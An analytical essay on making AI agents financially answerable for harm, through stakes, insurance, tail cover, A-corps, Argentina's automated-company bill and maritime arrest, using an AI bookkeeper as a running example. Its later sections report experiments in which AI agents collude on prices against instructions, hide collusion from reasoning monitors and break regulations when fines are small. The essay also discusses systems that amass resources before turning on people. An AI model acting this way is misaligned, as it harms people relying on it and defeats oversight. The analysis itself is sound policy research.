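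Staking makes a system's money easier to collect but does not add to it. If the bookkeeping system stakes its whole $100,000, firm A is sure to recover a tenth of a $1,000,000 loss. In Shavell's terms, the system is as judgment-proof as before, unless it would otherwise have hidden its savings. The same $100,000 would pay for about seven years of insurance covering the whole loss, at $14,300 a year.

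A new agent has nothing to stake. Xu proposes "reputation capital", a score based on past work that the agent could pledge in place of money and would lose if it defaulted. But a lost score compensates nobody, and it deters an agent only if the agent cannot start again under a new name. Raising the required stake after a failure causes another problem, because a system that has just forfeited $100,000 and must now post $200,000 is out of business. That may be appropriate for a careless system, but it is harsh on one that lost its deposit to a false alarm.

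Xu also describes programmable wallets, which could limit an agent's daily spending or keep a minimum balance in reserve. The bookkeeping system might have to keep $60,000 in reserve and use the other $40,000 for computing and premiums. Clients could check that the reserve was still there, but somebody would still have to decide when to pay it out.

### Assets in a company's name

A company can hold assets for an AI system without locking them up. This is part of the idea behind the A-corp, a registered company that humans own and AI systems run. A client firm would contract with the company, so it would know whom to sue even if the company had since taken on another client.

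Arbel and colleagues propose a public register that would name the human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once the register recorded it. The AI manager would receive a secret digital key, which it could use to issue narrower permissions to other AI systems. One might be allowed only to read the accounts, and another to spend up to $100. A business dealing with any of them could check its permission against the register in a fraction of a second. Anything done with a valid key or permission would count as the company's own act, so the company could not avoid liability by arguing that a subordinate AI system had acted on its own.

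An ordinary court would decide when the company had to pay. A court is slower than a rule run on a log, but it can consider whether an entry in firm A's books was reasonable. Firm A could therefore sue over the misdated revenue, for which Verifiable Agent Insurance would pay nothing.

The A-corp's weakness is that it may have no money by then. Arbel and colleagues set no minimum capital, although they expect that clients with a lot at stake may refuse to deal with a company that looks unable to pay. That option protects firm A better than the bank, which did not choose the bookkeeper. The register would record owners, keys and permissions, but not the company's balance. The European Parliament's proposed register of robots would at least have shown how much each robot's fund covered.

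An owner could also pay itself all of the company's assets as dividends and close it down, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose the company has $100,000, and nobody has yet found the error in firm A's books. The company looks solvent, so the owner takes a dividend of $90,000. When firm A finds the error, only $10,000 is left. American law lets creditors reverse some such transfers, but firm A would have to show that the owner, when nobody knew about the error, meant to cheat creditors or left the company with unreasonably little.

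An owner can also limit what victims can collect by dividing a business among many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a New York taxi had run down a pedestrian. Carlton allegedly held shares in ten companies, each with two taxis and only the $10,000 of insurance per taxi that the law required. New York's highest court decided that this was not enough to make him pay personally. Someone with ten AI bookkeepers could likewise give each one its own company and a few thousand dollars.

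Arbel and colleagues think that the cost of registering and funding each company would discourage this, and they want courts to be quick to hold owners liable for such manoeuvres. But without a required minimum, owners can put in as little money as they like. A legislature could fix this by requiring each A-corp to keep a set sum in escrow, though owners would then bear the cost of leaving that money idle.

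### Argentina's bill

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would create "automated companies" run by AI agents. Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib discuss the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The bill would require the company to declare in its charter that it was automated, include "Automatizada" in its name, and answer with its assets for harm done by its AI agents. They approve of making the company's assets answerable, but object that the bill provides no register of digital keys and does not require owners to identify themselves, so victims may be unable to prove which company's agent harmed them. This matters most when an unknown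 agent harms a stranger, whereas Firm A would have the company's name on its contract.

The most autonomous kind of company in the Argentine bill resembles a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which makes decisions through rules on a shared ledger. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise DAOs, and Arbel and colleagues treat those laws as a precedent for the A-corp. Stanciuc reports, from legal analyses of the draft, that the Argentine company would still need a human representative to sign whatever the law requires a person to sign, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

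Unlimited liability makes all of a person's wealth available to pay the company's debts without requiring any of it to be set aside. But the words "at formation" appear to limit this liability to the company's early debts. If the bookkeeping error happened two years after formation, the victims would probably have a claim only on the company's own assets, which might be very small. Even a liable promoter would be as judgment-proof as the AI system if they had few assets.

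The bill would replace a 1972 companies law. A Senate committee heard the minister responsible, Federico Sturzenegger, on 24 June and adjourned without issuing a report (Muñoz 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The proposal drew objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs. The committee resumed its debate in August (Ybarra 2026, *Senado*). The bill was still in committee then, and senators may have changed its terms since.

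### Ring-fenced funds and arrested ships

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests a "digital peculium", under which an AI agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do. The idea is modelled on the Roman *peculium*, a separate fund that a slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner's liability for the slave's dealings was limited to the value of the fund. The capital or insurance requirement would supply the minimum funding that the A-corp lacks.

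Roman creditors also had to deal with owners who moved assets out of a slave's fund. They could count anything the owner had fraudulently withdrawn as still in the fund, but the owner could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. A developer could exploit a similar deduction today. If the bookkeeping system had $100,000 in its fund and owed its developer $60,000 for computing, only $40,000 would be left for firm A and the bank. A modern version would therefore need to pay victims before it paid the owner.

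The *peculium* legally belonged to the slave's owner, so it is a better model for an AI system that has an owner than for one that is free to take its savings to another firm. Leibo and colleagues draw on maritime law for systems with no identifiable owner, such as one that keeps earning enough to pay for its servers after its owner has died.

A claimant can ask a court to arrest a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody pays the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues propose that courts could similarly seize an AI system's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. Shipowners usually free an arrested ship by posting a bond or guarantee. Arrest therefore forces somebody to provide security only after a dispute begins, so no money is tied up on voyages where nothing goes wrong. If a court suspended the bookkeeping system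 in the middle of its work for firm B, firm B might post security itself to get its accounts finished.

But a ship is valuable, takes a long time to replace and has to come into port. The bookkeeping system's software might fetch almost nothing at auction, because its developer could sell anyone access to the same model. The system could also transfer its money in seconds, before a court learned of the claim.

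A system under arrest might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which the owners of an indebted business set up to carry on without the debts. They discuss several ways to make it harder, including a register that ties a forfeitable deposit to each agent's identity and model providers that refuse to run unregistered agents. Arbel and colleagues would also consider making businesses share liability if they fail to check an agent's registration. A court could then seize the registration, which would be worth roughly what a new one would cost the system. A $100,000 deposit for each new registration would give the system a strong reason to keep its old name and face the claim, but it would also tie up money that ship arrest leaves free.

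## Keeping harms payable after the AI system changes principals

Errors in accounts can take years to surface, and by then the AI system may have a new principal. Suppose the bookkeeping system starts work for firm A in January of year 1 and makes its $1,000,000 error that March. It moves to firm B in July of year 2. An auditor finds the error in September of year 3, and firm A and the bank look for someone to cover their losses.

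Suppose also that firm A had told the system to count customers' advance payments as revenue on the day they arrived. The system keeps doing this at firm B, though nobody there asked it to. In October of year 2, an investor relies on firm B's inflated accounts and pays $600,000 too much for a stake in the firm. This loss also comes to light in September of year 3. The false entries are in firm B's books, but the system learned the practice at firm A. It could just as easily have picked up the habit from how firm A's staff worked, without being told.

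### Occurrence cover, claims-made cover and the tail

Whether a liability policy pays for the error at firm A depends on whether it is an occurrence policy or a claims-made policy. An occurrence policy pays for harm done while it was in force, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy pays only if the claim arrives while it is in force, and it usually excludes work done before a date named in the policy. If the system drops a claims-made policy when it leaves firm A, it has no cover for later claims about its work there, even if it paid every premium.

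Tail cover fills this gap. The departing worker, or someone else, pays the old insurer once, and the insurer agrees to accept later claims about work done while the policy ran. Alternatively, the new insurer can cover the earlier work, an arrangement American doctors call "nose" cover.

| Security | Error at firm A | Error at firm B that began with firm A's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence cover every year | Year 1 policy pays | Year 2 policy pays |
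| Claims-made cover, with a new policy for work at firm B | Nobody pays | New policy pays, if still in force |
| The same, plus tail cover for work at firm A | Tail cover pays | New policy pays, if still in force |
| A surety bond for each job | Firm A's bond pays, if it covers losses found later | Firm B's bond pays |
| $100,000 in escrow, returned a year after each job ends | Nothing, because the bank returned the money in July of year 3 | $100,000 at most |

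Insurers of AI systems have good reason to prefer claims-made cover. At the end of each year they know which claims they have to cover and can change the price, whereas an occurrence insurer may still be paying for a model's errors long after the developer has replaced the model. Testudo's policy is already claims-made.

### What doctors pay when they leave

American doctors face the same gap when they change employers. Tail cover typically requires a single payment of 150% to 300% of the last annual premium, or from $4,000 to more than $180,000, according to *Tail coverage malpractice insurance*, a guide from Sermo, a social network for doctors. The American College of Physicians gives a slightly lower figure of up to 150% to 200% of a typical annual premium.

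At the premium of $14,300 worked out earlier for the bookkeeping system, a tail would cost about $21,500 to $43,000. That price covers errors already made but not yet discovered, so it is not simply a penalty for leaving. If errors take two years on average to come to light, a system that has worked for many years will have about two years' worth of undiscovered errors at any time. At $10,000 a year, those errors will cost $20,000 on average, or $28,600 with the insurer's expenses, which is twice the premium. An occurrence insurer would have collected this money through its earlier premiums. A claims-made insurer charges less at first, because few claims about recent work have had time to arrive, and collects the rest when the policy ends.

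Who pays for tail cover depends on the employment contract. When Sermo asked its member doctors about their current or most recent contract, 41% said the employer paid the whole cost and 29% said they paid it themselves. A further 13% had a conditional arrangement, and 14% had a contract with no tail provision, which usually leaves the doctor to pay. Only 16% had ever used nose cover from a new employer to avoid buying a tail.

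The conditional arrangements reward doctors for staying. The Hospitalist's *Can you negotiate your tail coverage?* describes as typical an arrangement in which the employer pays a fifth of the tail if the doctor leaves in the first year, and another fifth for each further year until it pays the whole amount. The Hospitalist's *Who Pays the Premium?* adds that contracts often make doctors pay for the tail if they break a promise not to compete. Firm A could use the same clause to charge the bookkeeping system for joining a rival. An owner would most like to prevent moves to rivals, but the economic argument for free choice depends most on those moves.

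In Sermo's poll of doctors, 58% said the cost of tail insurance at least moderately influenced their decisions about leaving a job, and 18% said it was enough by itself to keep them in a job they would rather leave. Garvey warns in *5 things resident physicians need to know about tail insurance*, written for the American Medical Association, that this insurance could for years make it harder for young doctors to change jobs.

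Yet doctors move often. Darves, in *Preparing to Make a Physician Practice Move*, cites a survey by the staffing company CHG Healthcare in which 62% of doctors had changed jobs or job types between 2022 and 2024. The cost of tail coverage probably delays some moves and prevents a few, but the size of the effect is unknown. Neither survey compares doctors who would have to pay for a tail with similar doctors who would not, and Sermo polled its own members about their feelings.

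The cost of the tail could matter more to an AI system, which may have less time to recover the money. If a better model will replace the bookkeeping system within two years, firm B must pay it at least $14,300 a year more than firm A did to cover a $28,600 tail. Doctors who retire can sometimes get the tail free, but Sermo reports that insurers often require five to ten years of continuous cover first, and few AI models stay in use that long.

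Firm B could offer nose cover instead. Firm B's insurer would then cover errors in firm A's books, so it would want to inspect those books first. Firm A has little reason to open them for a bookkeeper that is leaving.

### When the cover belongs to the principal

More simply, firm A could insure everything its AI systems do, as hospitals often insure their doctors. Firm A usually has more money than the system, and a system that leaves would owe nothing for the policy. But the victims then depend on firm A's survival, and so does the system if the law can hold it liable.

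This has gone wrong at several American hospital groups. Steward Health Care covered its doctors through a captive insurer, a company it owned, based in Panama. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that during Steward's bankruptcy, Massachusetts officials told the court that the insurer relied on Steward for the money to pay claims. Steward said it had reserved $6 million for malpractice claims across its whole network, or about $4,300 for each of the 1,400 medical professionals the insurer was supposed to cover. Claims against Steward's doctors in Massachusetts alone averaged $8 million a year. Officials warned that doctors without adequate cover could be personally liable.

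ProPublica reported that doctors at Prospect Medical, another chain that insured itself, discovered after its collapse that they had no cover for claims or legal costs, and that injured patients risked having no recourse. According to The Hospitalist, former trainees at Hahnemann, a hospital that also went bankrupt, asked the judge to put their tail cover ahead of other creditors' claims. Many were getting quotes they could not afford.

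If firm A had insured itself and failed in year 3, the bank would be in the same position as Prospect's patients. Separate insurers and regular checks on reserves would reduce this risk. Letting the system hold its own policy would also reduce it, because firm A's failure would not end that policy.

### How ships carry proof of insurance

Shipping has a working system of compulsory insurance for property that often changes hands. A 1992 convention, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *An Act to amend the Marine Liability Act* (2009), applies to tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo. A 2001 convention on spills of bunker oil, the fuel that ships burn, has been in force since 2008 and requires insurance for ships above 1,000 gross tonnage. Its text is in the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Bunker Oil Pollution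 Damage, 2001* (2002).

The shipowner buys insurance or gets a guarantee from a bank. A government authority checks it and issues a certificate naming the ship, the owner, the insurer and the dates of cover. In Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency asks for a "Blue Card" from an insurer it has approved. The ship carries the certificate, and its registry keeps a copy. Countries in the scheme must not let their own ships operate without a certificate, and they must make sure that foreign ships entering their ports have cover. An owner who registers a ship in a lax country therefore still needs cover to trade with countries in the scheme.

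Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer may use most of the owner's defences, but not the owner's bankruptcy. It may also refuse to pay for the owner's wilful misconduct. It may not use any other defence it would have had against the owner, such as an unpaid premium or a false answer on the application form. If AI bookkeepers had this kind of cover, the bank could collect even if the system had hidden a change to its model from the insurer. But if the system itself was the insured, the insurer could still refuse to pay for theft by the system, because that would be wilful misconduct.

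In exchange, the owner's liability is strict but limited. The tanker convention sets the limit at 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (an international unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar) for a ship of up to 5,000 tons. It adds 631 for each further ton, up to 89.77 million, so a 50,000-ton tanker has a limit of about 32.9 million. If the claims exceed the limit, each victim gets a proportionate share. An owner who caused the spill intentionally or recklessly is liable without limit, but the insurer's liability stays limited. For bookkeepers, a legislature could base the limit on the size of the accounts and of the loans that depend on them.

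The duty to have cover follows the ship, since its next owner cannot trade without a valid certificate. The policy itself does not necessarily follow it. The certificate names one owner and covers that owner's liability, and neither convention says that the cover passes to a buyer. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that firm B may not hire the bookkeeping system unless the system has current cover for its new work and continuing cover for its old work. The conventions do not need an equivalent of the continuing cover, because the old owner remains liable for spills that happened before the sale.

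Marine insurers have resisted extending the model even within shipping. IUMI's *Policy Agenda* (2025) reports that the union, which represents marine insurers internationally, opposed both compulsory insurance and direct claims during a review of the convention on collisions, and that national maritime law associations largely supported its position. A legislature that tried to impose both on insurers of AI systems should expect similar opposition.

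### Rules for cover that outlasts the job

The ship liability conventions and doctors' malpractice tail coverage already contain most of the rules that AI systems would need for a scheme that stays in force when they change principals.

An escrow agent needs to hold the money for a minimum period before returning it. If half of the remaining undiscovered errors come to light each year, a one-year wait misses half of the errors still undiscovered when the system left, and a three-year wait misses an eighth. The period should also be at least as long as the time victims have to sue. Under both ship conventions, victims must sue within three years of the damage and within six years of the incident that caused it.

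Long waits cause deposits to pile up. A system that changed principals every year and faced a three-year wait would need four deposits at once, one for its current job and three for earlier ones. At $100,000 each, they would total four times what the bookkeeping system owns. The rule could release a deposit early if the system bought tail cover. Leaving $100,000 idle for three years costs about $15,000 at 5% a year. Tail cover at twice the premium costs more, $28,600, but covers $1,000,000.

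Insurers and sureties must not be able to cancel cover for work already done. Under the ship conventions, a policy qualifies only if the insurer must give the authorities three months' notice before ending it early, unless the owner surrenders the certificate or gets a new one. The notice period protects future victims while the owner finds another insurer. Occurrence cover protects past victims automatically, because it pays for harm that happened during the policy even if the claim comes later. With claims-made cover, the law would have to make cover for later claims (the tail) part of the original policy, paid for in instalments, so that it did not depend on whether the system had $28,600 on the day it left.

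The hardest rule to write is how to divide a loss between successive principals. A former employer usually isn't liable for what a worker does in a new job, so without a special rule, firm B's security would cover the investor's whole $600,000 loss. Firm B could fairly object, because firm A gave the instruction.

Under both ship conventions, when a series of occurrences has the same origin, such as a leak that continues while the ship is sold, the owner at the time of the first occurrence is liable for all of them. If the misdated payments at both firms counted as one series, firm A's security would pay the investor. The investor could then claim from a single backer, and the firms would not have to argue over what percentage each owed. But a leak usually lasts days or weeks, while an AI system's bad habit could last for years under principals firm A had never heard of. Firm B would also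 have little reason to check its new bookkeeper if firm A paid for every inherited mistake.

When two ships spill oil together and nobody can reasonably separate the damage, the conventions make the owners jointly liable. A victim can collect the full amount from either owner, and the owners divide the cost afterwards. Joint liability would protect the investor better if one of the firms had failed. To divide the cost between the firms, the law might give firm B 90 days to test the system after the move. Firm A would bear losses from inherited errors made during that time, and firm B would bear losses from later ones. The system moved in July and the investor relied on the accounts in October, so most of the false entries would probably date from the first 90 days, and firm A would bear most of the loss.

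### Records, retraining and deletion

These rules work only if someone can establish what the system did in March of year 1. Arbel and colleagues imagine an investigation into a household's AI agents, which have used a defence contractor's network without permission. Three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The bookkeeping claim arises even later, two and a half years after the error.

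Someone would therefore have to keep the system's logs, instructions, stored memory and exact model version until the deadline for claims passed. Firm A will want the system to leave confidential information behind when it moves, so a neutral party should hold a sealed copy of these records. Otherwise the firm that gave the bad instruction could be the only one with a record of it.

An expert could test a stored version of the AI system in a way that is impossible with a human bookkeeper, by giving it firm B's documents with and without the memory of firm A's instruction. One run of each kind would prove little, because the same model can give different answers to the same question, but the expert could repeat the test hundreds of times. If the system misdated the payments only when it remembered the instruction, that would be strong evidence that firm A caused the error.

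Retraining the system after the move could correct the habit and protect firm B's later clients. It would not change who owed money for the earlier harm, as long as the law attached the debt to a registered identity rather than to one version of the software. The A-corp does this by making a company the debtor, so its owners can replace the model that runs it without changing what it owes. But if the developer overwrote the only copy of the old version, the expert could no longer run the test. If the developer did this after hearing of a claim, a court might assume that the test result would have counted against it.

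A deleted system can no longer earn money to repay a surety, explain its entries or be penalised by losing future work. Its savings may still exist, but the law would have to settle who holds them and whether victims are paid before other creditors. Insurance can still pay after deletion if victims can claim directly from the insurer, much as the ship conventions let them do after a shipowner has been wound up. Claims-made cover needs special care because a deleted system cannot renew its policy or buy tail cover for claims made after the policy ends. A system that expects to be deleted soon also has less reason to be careful, even if its insurer will still pay victims. Whether the developer should also remain liable is a separate question.

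### An architecture that rules out the gap

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which an AI agent would always have a principal. In its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an independent registry ties every agent to an identified person or company that answers for it. Software checks each act in advance against the agent's contracts and instructions, and can allow it, block it or refer it to a human. Participating businesses refuse to deal with agents that have no valid registration.

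An agent that worked on its own behalf could not register, because registration requires clear ownership. An agent that lost its principal would lose its authority when its digital credential expired or when it failed to report back on time. The bookkeeping system could still move from firm A to firm B, but only through a transfer of ownership or control recorded in the registry, and it would have no say in that transfer.

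AULA deals well with a danger that insurance does not address: the law can hold a principal to deals its former agent makes with someone who doesn't know that the agent's authority has ended. Blycha and colleagues cite *Drew v Nunn* (1879), in which an English court held a man liable for his agent's purchases from a trader even though his insanity had ended the agent's authority. If the bookkeeping system ordered software in firm A's name after July of year 2, firm A might have to pay. Under AULA, the supplier's own software would reject the order once it received notice of the withdrawal.

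The design also produces many of the records needed for a late claim. Registration establishes the agent's identity and the state of its model, and the checking software confirms both before each act. An unauthorised update can end the agent's authority. The records remain after the agent is gone, and whoever keeps them for other people would owe duties to a court or regulator. The log for March of year 1 would record which version made the entry, on whose authority and under which instructions.

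Payment is less certain. Contracts between companies in the scheme would specify whether a guarantee, escrow or insurance backed their agents, so firm A's contract with the bookkeeper's provider could include such a clause. If the bank had no contract, it would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that a determined operator could run agents outside the scheme. They have not yet published measurements of how well the scheme works.

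AULA avoids the accountability objection by not allowing the freedom that causes it. A system between principals could not earn anything, so it could not pay for tail cover or repay a surety. But Blycha and colleagues say that if the law recognised the agent as a person, obligations could attach to the agent itself without changes to the structure. The registry could then record a backer and an expiry date for the agent's cover, as a ship's certificate does, and businesses could turn the agent away when the cover ran out.

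## Whether money at risk makes an AI system accountable

Money set aside in advance is a good way to compensate victims, within its limits and exclusions. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, quoted in Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), think an AI agent could not usefully be sued unless it had assets of its own "capable of being seized by a court".

A public fund would compensate victims just as well as a bond, insurance or escrow, even if nobody examined the system's conduct. Critics who raise the accountability objection also want the system to have a reason to take care, and they want somebody to answer for the harm and a way to stop the system from causing it again.

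### Why taking money could deter any AI system

Arbel and colleagues' "resource constraint thesis" is a general argument that money can deter AI systems. An AI agent pursues goals, and every goal takes resources. For example, an agent that runs a vending machine needs stock. All agents need computing power to run, and with more of it they can run extra copies and reason for longer. A court that can take an agent's resources can therefore make harmful choices set back the agent's goal, without knowing what that goal is. This requires only that the agent choose actions that advance its goal, even if it feels no fear and doesn't care about its own survival.

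They think the law needs this hold over the AI system as well as over its principal. If a Walmart employee murdered someone, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, because the employee knew the plan and could have prevented the murder by not committing it. Similarly, if Firm A checked every entry its bookkeeper made, it would lose most of the benefit of having one.

Arbel and colleagues add that competition would help, because AI-run companies that waste their money would run out of computing power and close, leaving the better-run ones. This would work slowly for rare accidents. A careless AI bookkeeper with a 1% annual chance of a serious error would work for about a century, on average, before making one. Until then it would save the cost of checking its work and could charge less than careful rivals, so competition might favour carelessness.

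AI safety researchers also commonly worry that goal-seeking systems tend to acquire resources. A system might behave well while it builds up assets, then turn on people once it is strong enough. Arbel and colleagues reply that a legal route to wealth would keep those assets where courts could see and confiscate them, and that other AI-run companies, which profit from trade, would have reason to help stop a rogue system. That reply is weakest for a system powerful enough to ignore the courts, which no bond or insurance policy would restrain either.

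### When the loss would not matter to the system

The argument depends on the system looking ahead. In the bookkeeping case, an auditor finds the error two and a half years after the system makes it. A 25% chance of losing a $100,000 bond is an expected loss of $25,000 only if the system expects to be running when the claim arrives. If new models replace half of all systems each year, the system has an 18% chance of still running then, and its expected loss falls to about $4,400.

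A deposit that the bank returns after three years has the same weakness, since a system that doesn't expect to still be running then has little reason to protect it. A system whose goal outlasts it, such as one that wants its successor to have the money, still has a reason to avoid forfeiting the deposit.

The penalty must also fall on whatever has the goal. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment never deters her. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs, or give Betty her savings before a court can take them. Ten copies of a bookkeeping system with a shared goal could avoid the penalty in a similar way, by giving the risky work to a copy with an empty account.

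The A-corp is meant to prevent this. Its AI managers would hesitate to share control of the company's money with any system that had different goals, so each company would roughly correspond to one group of systems with shared goals, and any damages would come out of money that group wanted. But copies that trusted one another could still run several companies and keep little money in one of them.

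Money at risk also deters an AI system only if the system expects to be caught. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents running on DeepSeek-R1 set prices for competing firms. The agents tended to keep prices high together even when their instructions told them not to collude. The researchers could also steer them towards collusion without leaving signs that another AI model could find in the agents' written reasoning. In his interview with Filan, Salib suggested that courts could award more than the harm done when wrongdoing is hard to detect. With a one-in-four chance of detection, damages would be four times the loss, so a system with $100,000 could not pay in full for a loss above $25,000.

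Finally, the system must value the money more than whatever it gains by breaking the rule, and the gain need not be money. A system that badly wants to finish firm A's accounts by Friday might skip the checks even if this puts its savings at risk.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives designed for people work on AI agents at all. Agents have no self-interest unless somebody builds it in, and an agent that pursued its own financial interests might be harder to align with human ones. Kolt also observes that AI agents often lack competence rather than motivation. A fine cannot give a bookkeeping system knowledge of an accounting rule, though it might lead the system to pay for a second check. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) defends the assumption that AI agents maximise money as plausible and useful, but concedes that it partly conflates the agents with the companies that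 provide them.

Arbel and colleagues need only assume that an AI system has some goal that takes resources, not that it is self-interested in Kolt's sense. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's agents act differently when money is at stake.

### Experiments with fines

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve AI models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a toner cartridge supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800. A state regulation favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, and the cheapest of those charged $5,200 and delivered more slowly. The researchers worded the regulation either as a requirement or as a plain statement that it existed. In some runs they also mentioned a fine of $2,400 with an audit "unlikely", $4,800 with an audit "possible", or $7,200 with an audit "likely".

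Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so the small fine would not deter a company that cared only about money. Several models complied less when the small fine was mentioned than when no fine was mentioned.

| Model | Requirement, no fine mentioned | Requirement, small fine | Plain statement, no fine mentioned | Plain statement, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
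| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

When the regulation was a requirement, the large fine brought Gemini's compliance back to 100%. Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, so it could easily be off by ten points, but the biggest drops are much larger than that. Some models hardly reacted. For example, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always obeyed the requirement, with or without the small fine.

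Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000), in which parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive. The models learned about the small fine and the unlikely audit together, so the low chance of an audit may have mattered more than the fine.

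If AI systems do treat small penalties as prices, some kinds of security could backfire. An escrow that pays a fixed 0.1 ETH for each misdirected email in effect sets a price for misdirecting one. Okamoto and colleagues advise companies to leave the amounts of fines out of instructions for models that react this way. That would be difficult with a system that posts its own deposit, since the system would need access to the amount.

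Money also influenced the models less than some other factors did. When the company's board had ordered them to put cost first, five of the twelve complied with the regulation at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. A likely fine of $7,200 should outweigh a saving of $2,400, so these models were following the board rather than comparing the amounts. With a plain statement and a small fine, an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or below. News that another company had paid a fine raised compliance, in Grok's case from 8% to 92% under the small fine. Publishing forfeited bonds might therefore deter other systems, though it could also harm the reputations of those that lost their bonds through a false alarm.

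In this experiment the company would have paid the fine, so the results show how AI models weigh a principal's money. A system might weigh its own money differently.

### Experiments with deposits and other penalties

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a staked deposit. In the simulation, ten robots controlled by AI models earned 100 units for each task. Some could collude by keeping work from the others or blocking their way. Each robot posted a deposit and lost it if the system manager confirmed that it had colluded. A robot that reported its partners before they did damage received their deposits.

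Without a deposit, the collusion rate was 100%. A deposit of 1,000 units, equal to the pay for ten tasks, reduced it to zero when Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled the robots. DeepSeek V3.2 still colluded 63% of the time at 1,000 and stopped only at 2,000. When the researchers removed the reward for reporting, DeepSeek's rate rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53% at 4,000. A larger deposit was therefore not always a better deterrent, and the chance that a partner would report the collusion seems to have mattered as much as the size of the loss. However, the money was simulated, and Liu and colleagues assume that the robots act to maximise their own payoff, an assumption that Kolt disputes.

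Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which pairs of AI-run firms chose how much to produce. A written ban on collusion made no reliable difference. Warnings, fines and suspensions together cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, with 90 runs under each arrangement, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the fines. In the pricing experiments with DeepSeek-R1, fines set by an AI "warden" generally had little effect.

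*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares AI agents with people in a game where four players decide how much of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot each round. In the last of ten rounds, people put in about 12 tokens more when players can punish one another than when they can't. The AI agents put in slightly less when punishment is possible, whatever the size of the model.

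More capable models may simply break fewer rules. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without the required approvals, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 incurred no fines, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. The comparison is only between models, so it doesn't show whether the better ones would have behaved worse without the fines.

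None of these agents had savings it could keep and use after the experiment, so the resource argument has not yet been tested directly. Still, the results suggest that a backer should test whether the particular penalty deters the particular model, rather than assume that a deposit will.

### Why payment may not count as answering for harm

Some legal theorists think that a victim is owed more than money. In *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020), John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky defend civil recourse theory, which holds that tort law gives people who have been wronged the power to call the wrongdoer to account in court, where they may obtain damages. Liability insurance is compatible with this theory, because the victim can still sue and can choose to settle. Schemes that replace the lawsuit are harder to reconcile with it. Under Karnow's registry, for instance, firm A would receive its money without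 anyone deciding whether the bookkeeper had done wrong.

Courts can already seize property that nobody considers responsible for anything. Alexander and colleagues cite *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), one of many cases in which American courts have decided what happens to property whose owner was absent or unknown. An AI system's deposit could be like the wine, a convenient thing to seize, unless the system also owes duties and has to respond when somebody alleges that it broke them.

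The philosopher John Danaher raised a different problem in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). When somebody suffers serious harm, people tend to look for a culprit who deserves punishment. A robot is not a fitting target, and its makers and users may have done nothing bad enough to deserve punishment. Danaher feared that people would then punish scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. Security does not close this gap, because a payment of any size does not make anyone deserve blame. The gap matters less for misdated revenue than for a death, and Danaher noted that people who want the law to abandon retribution might welcome it.

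Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people would use AI systems with legal personhood to shield themselves from liability. They cited the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to support the price of tin and collapsed in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The English courts held that the council was a separate legal person and that its member governments did not have to pay its debts. A developer could similarly put risky work in the name of a bookkeeping system that owned $100,000. Lynn LoPucki, whose work Brensing discusses, shares this worry about companies run by algorithms and wants laws to prevent them from forming without adequate human oversight.

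A security requirement makes an AI system less useful for protecting its developer from liability, because a system that must carry $1,000,000 of cover has insurance to pay claims. But the requirement could also make that protection seem more respectable. Once the insurer has paid, firm A has less reason to ask whether the developer knew about the fault.

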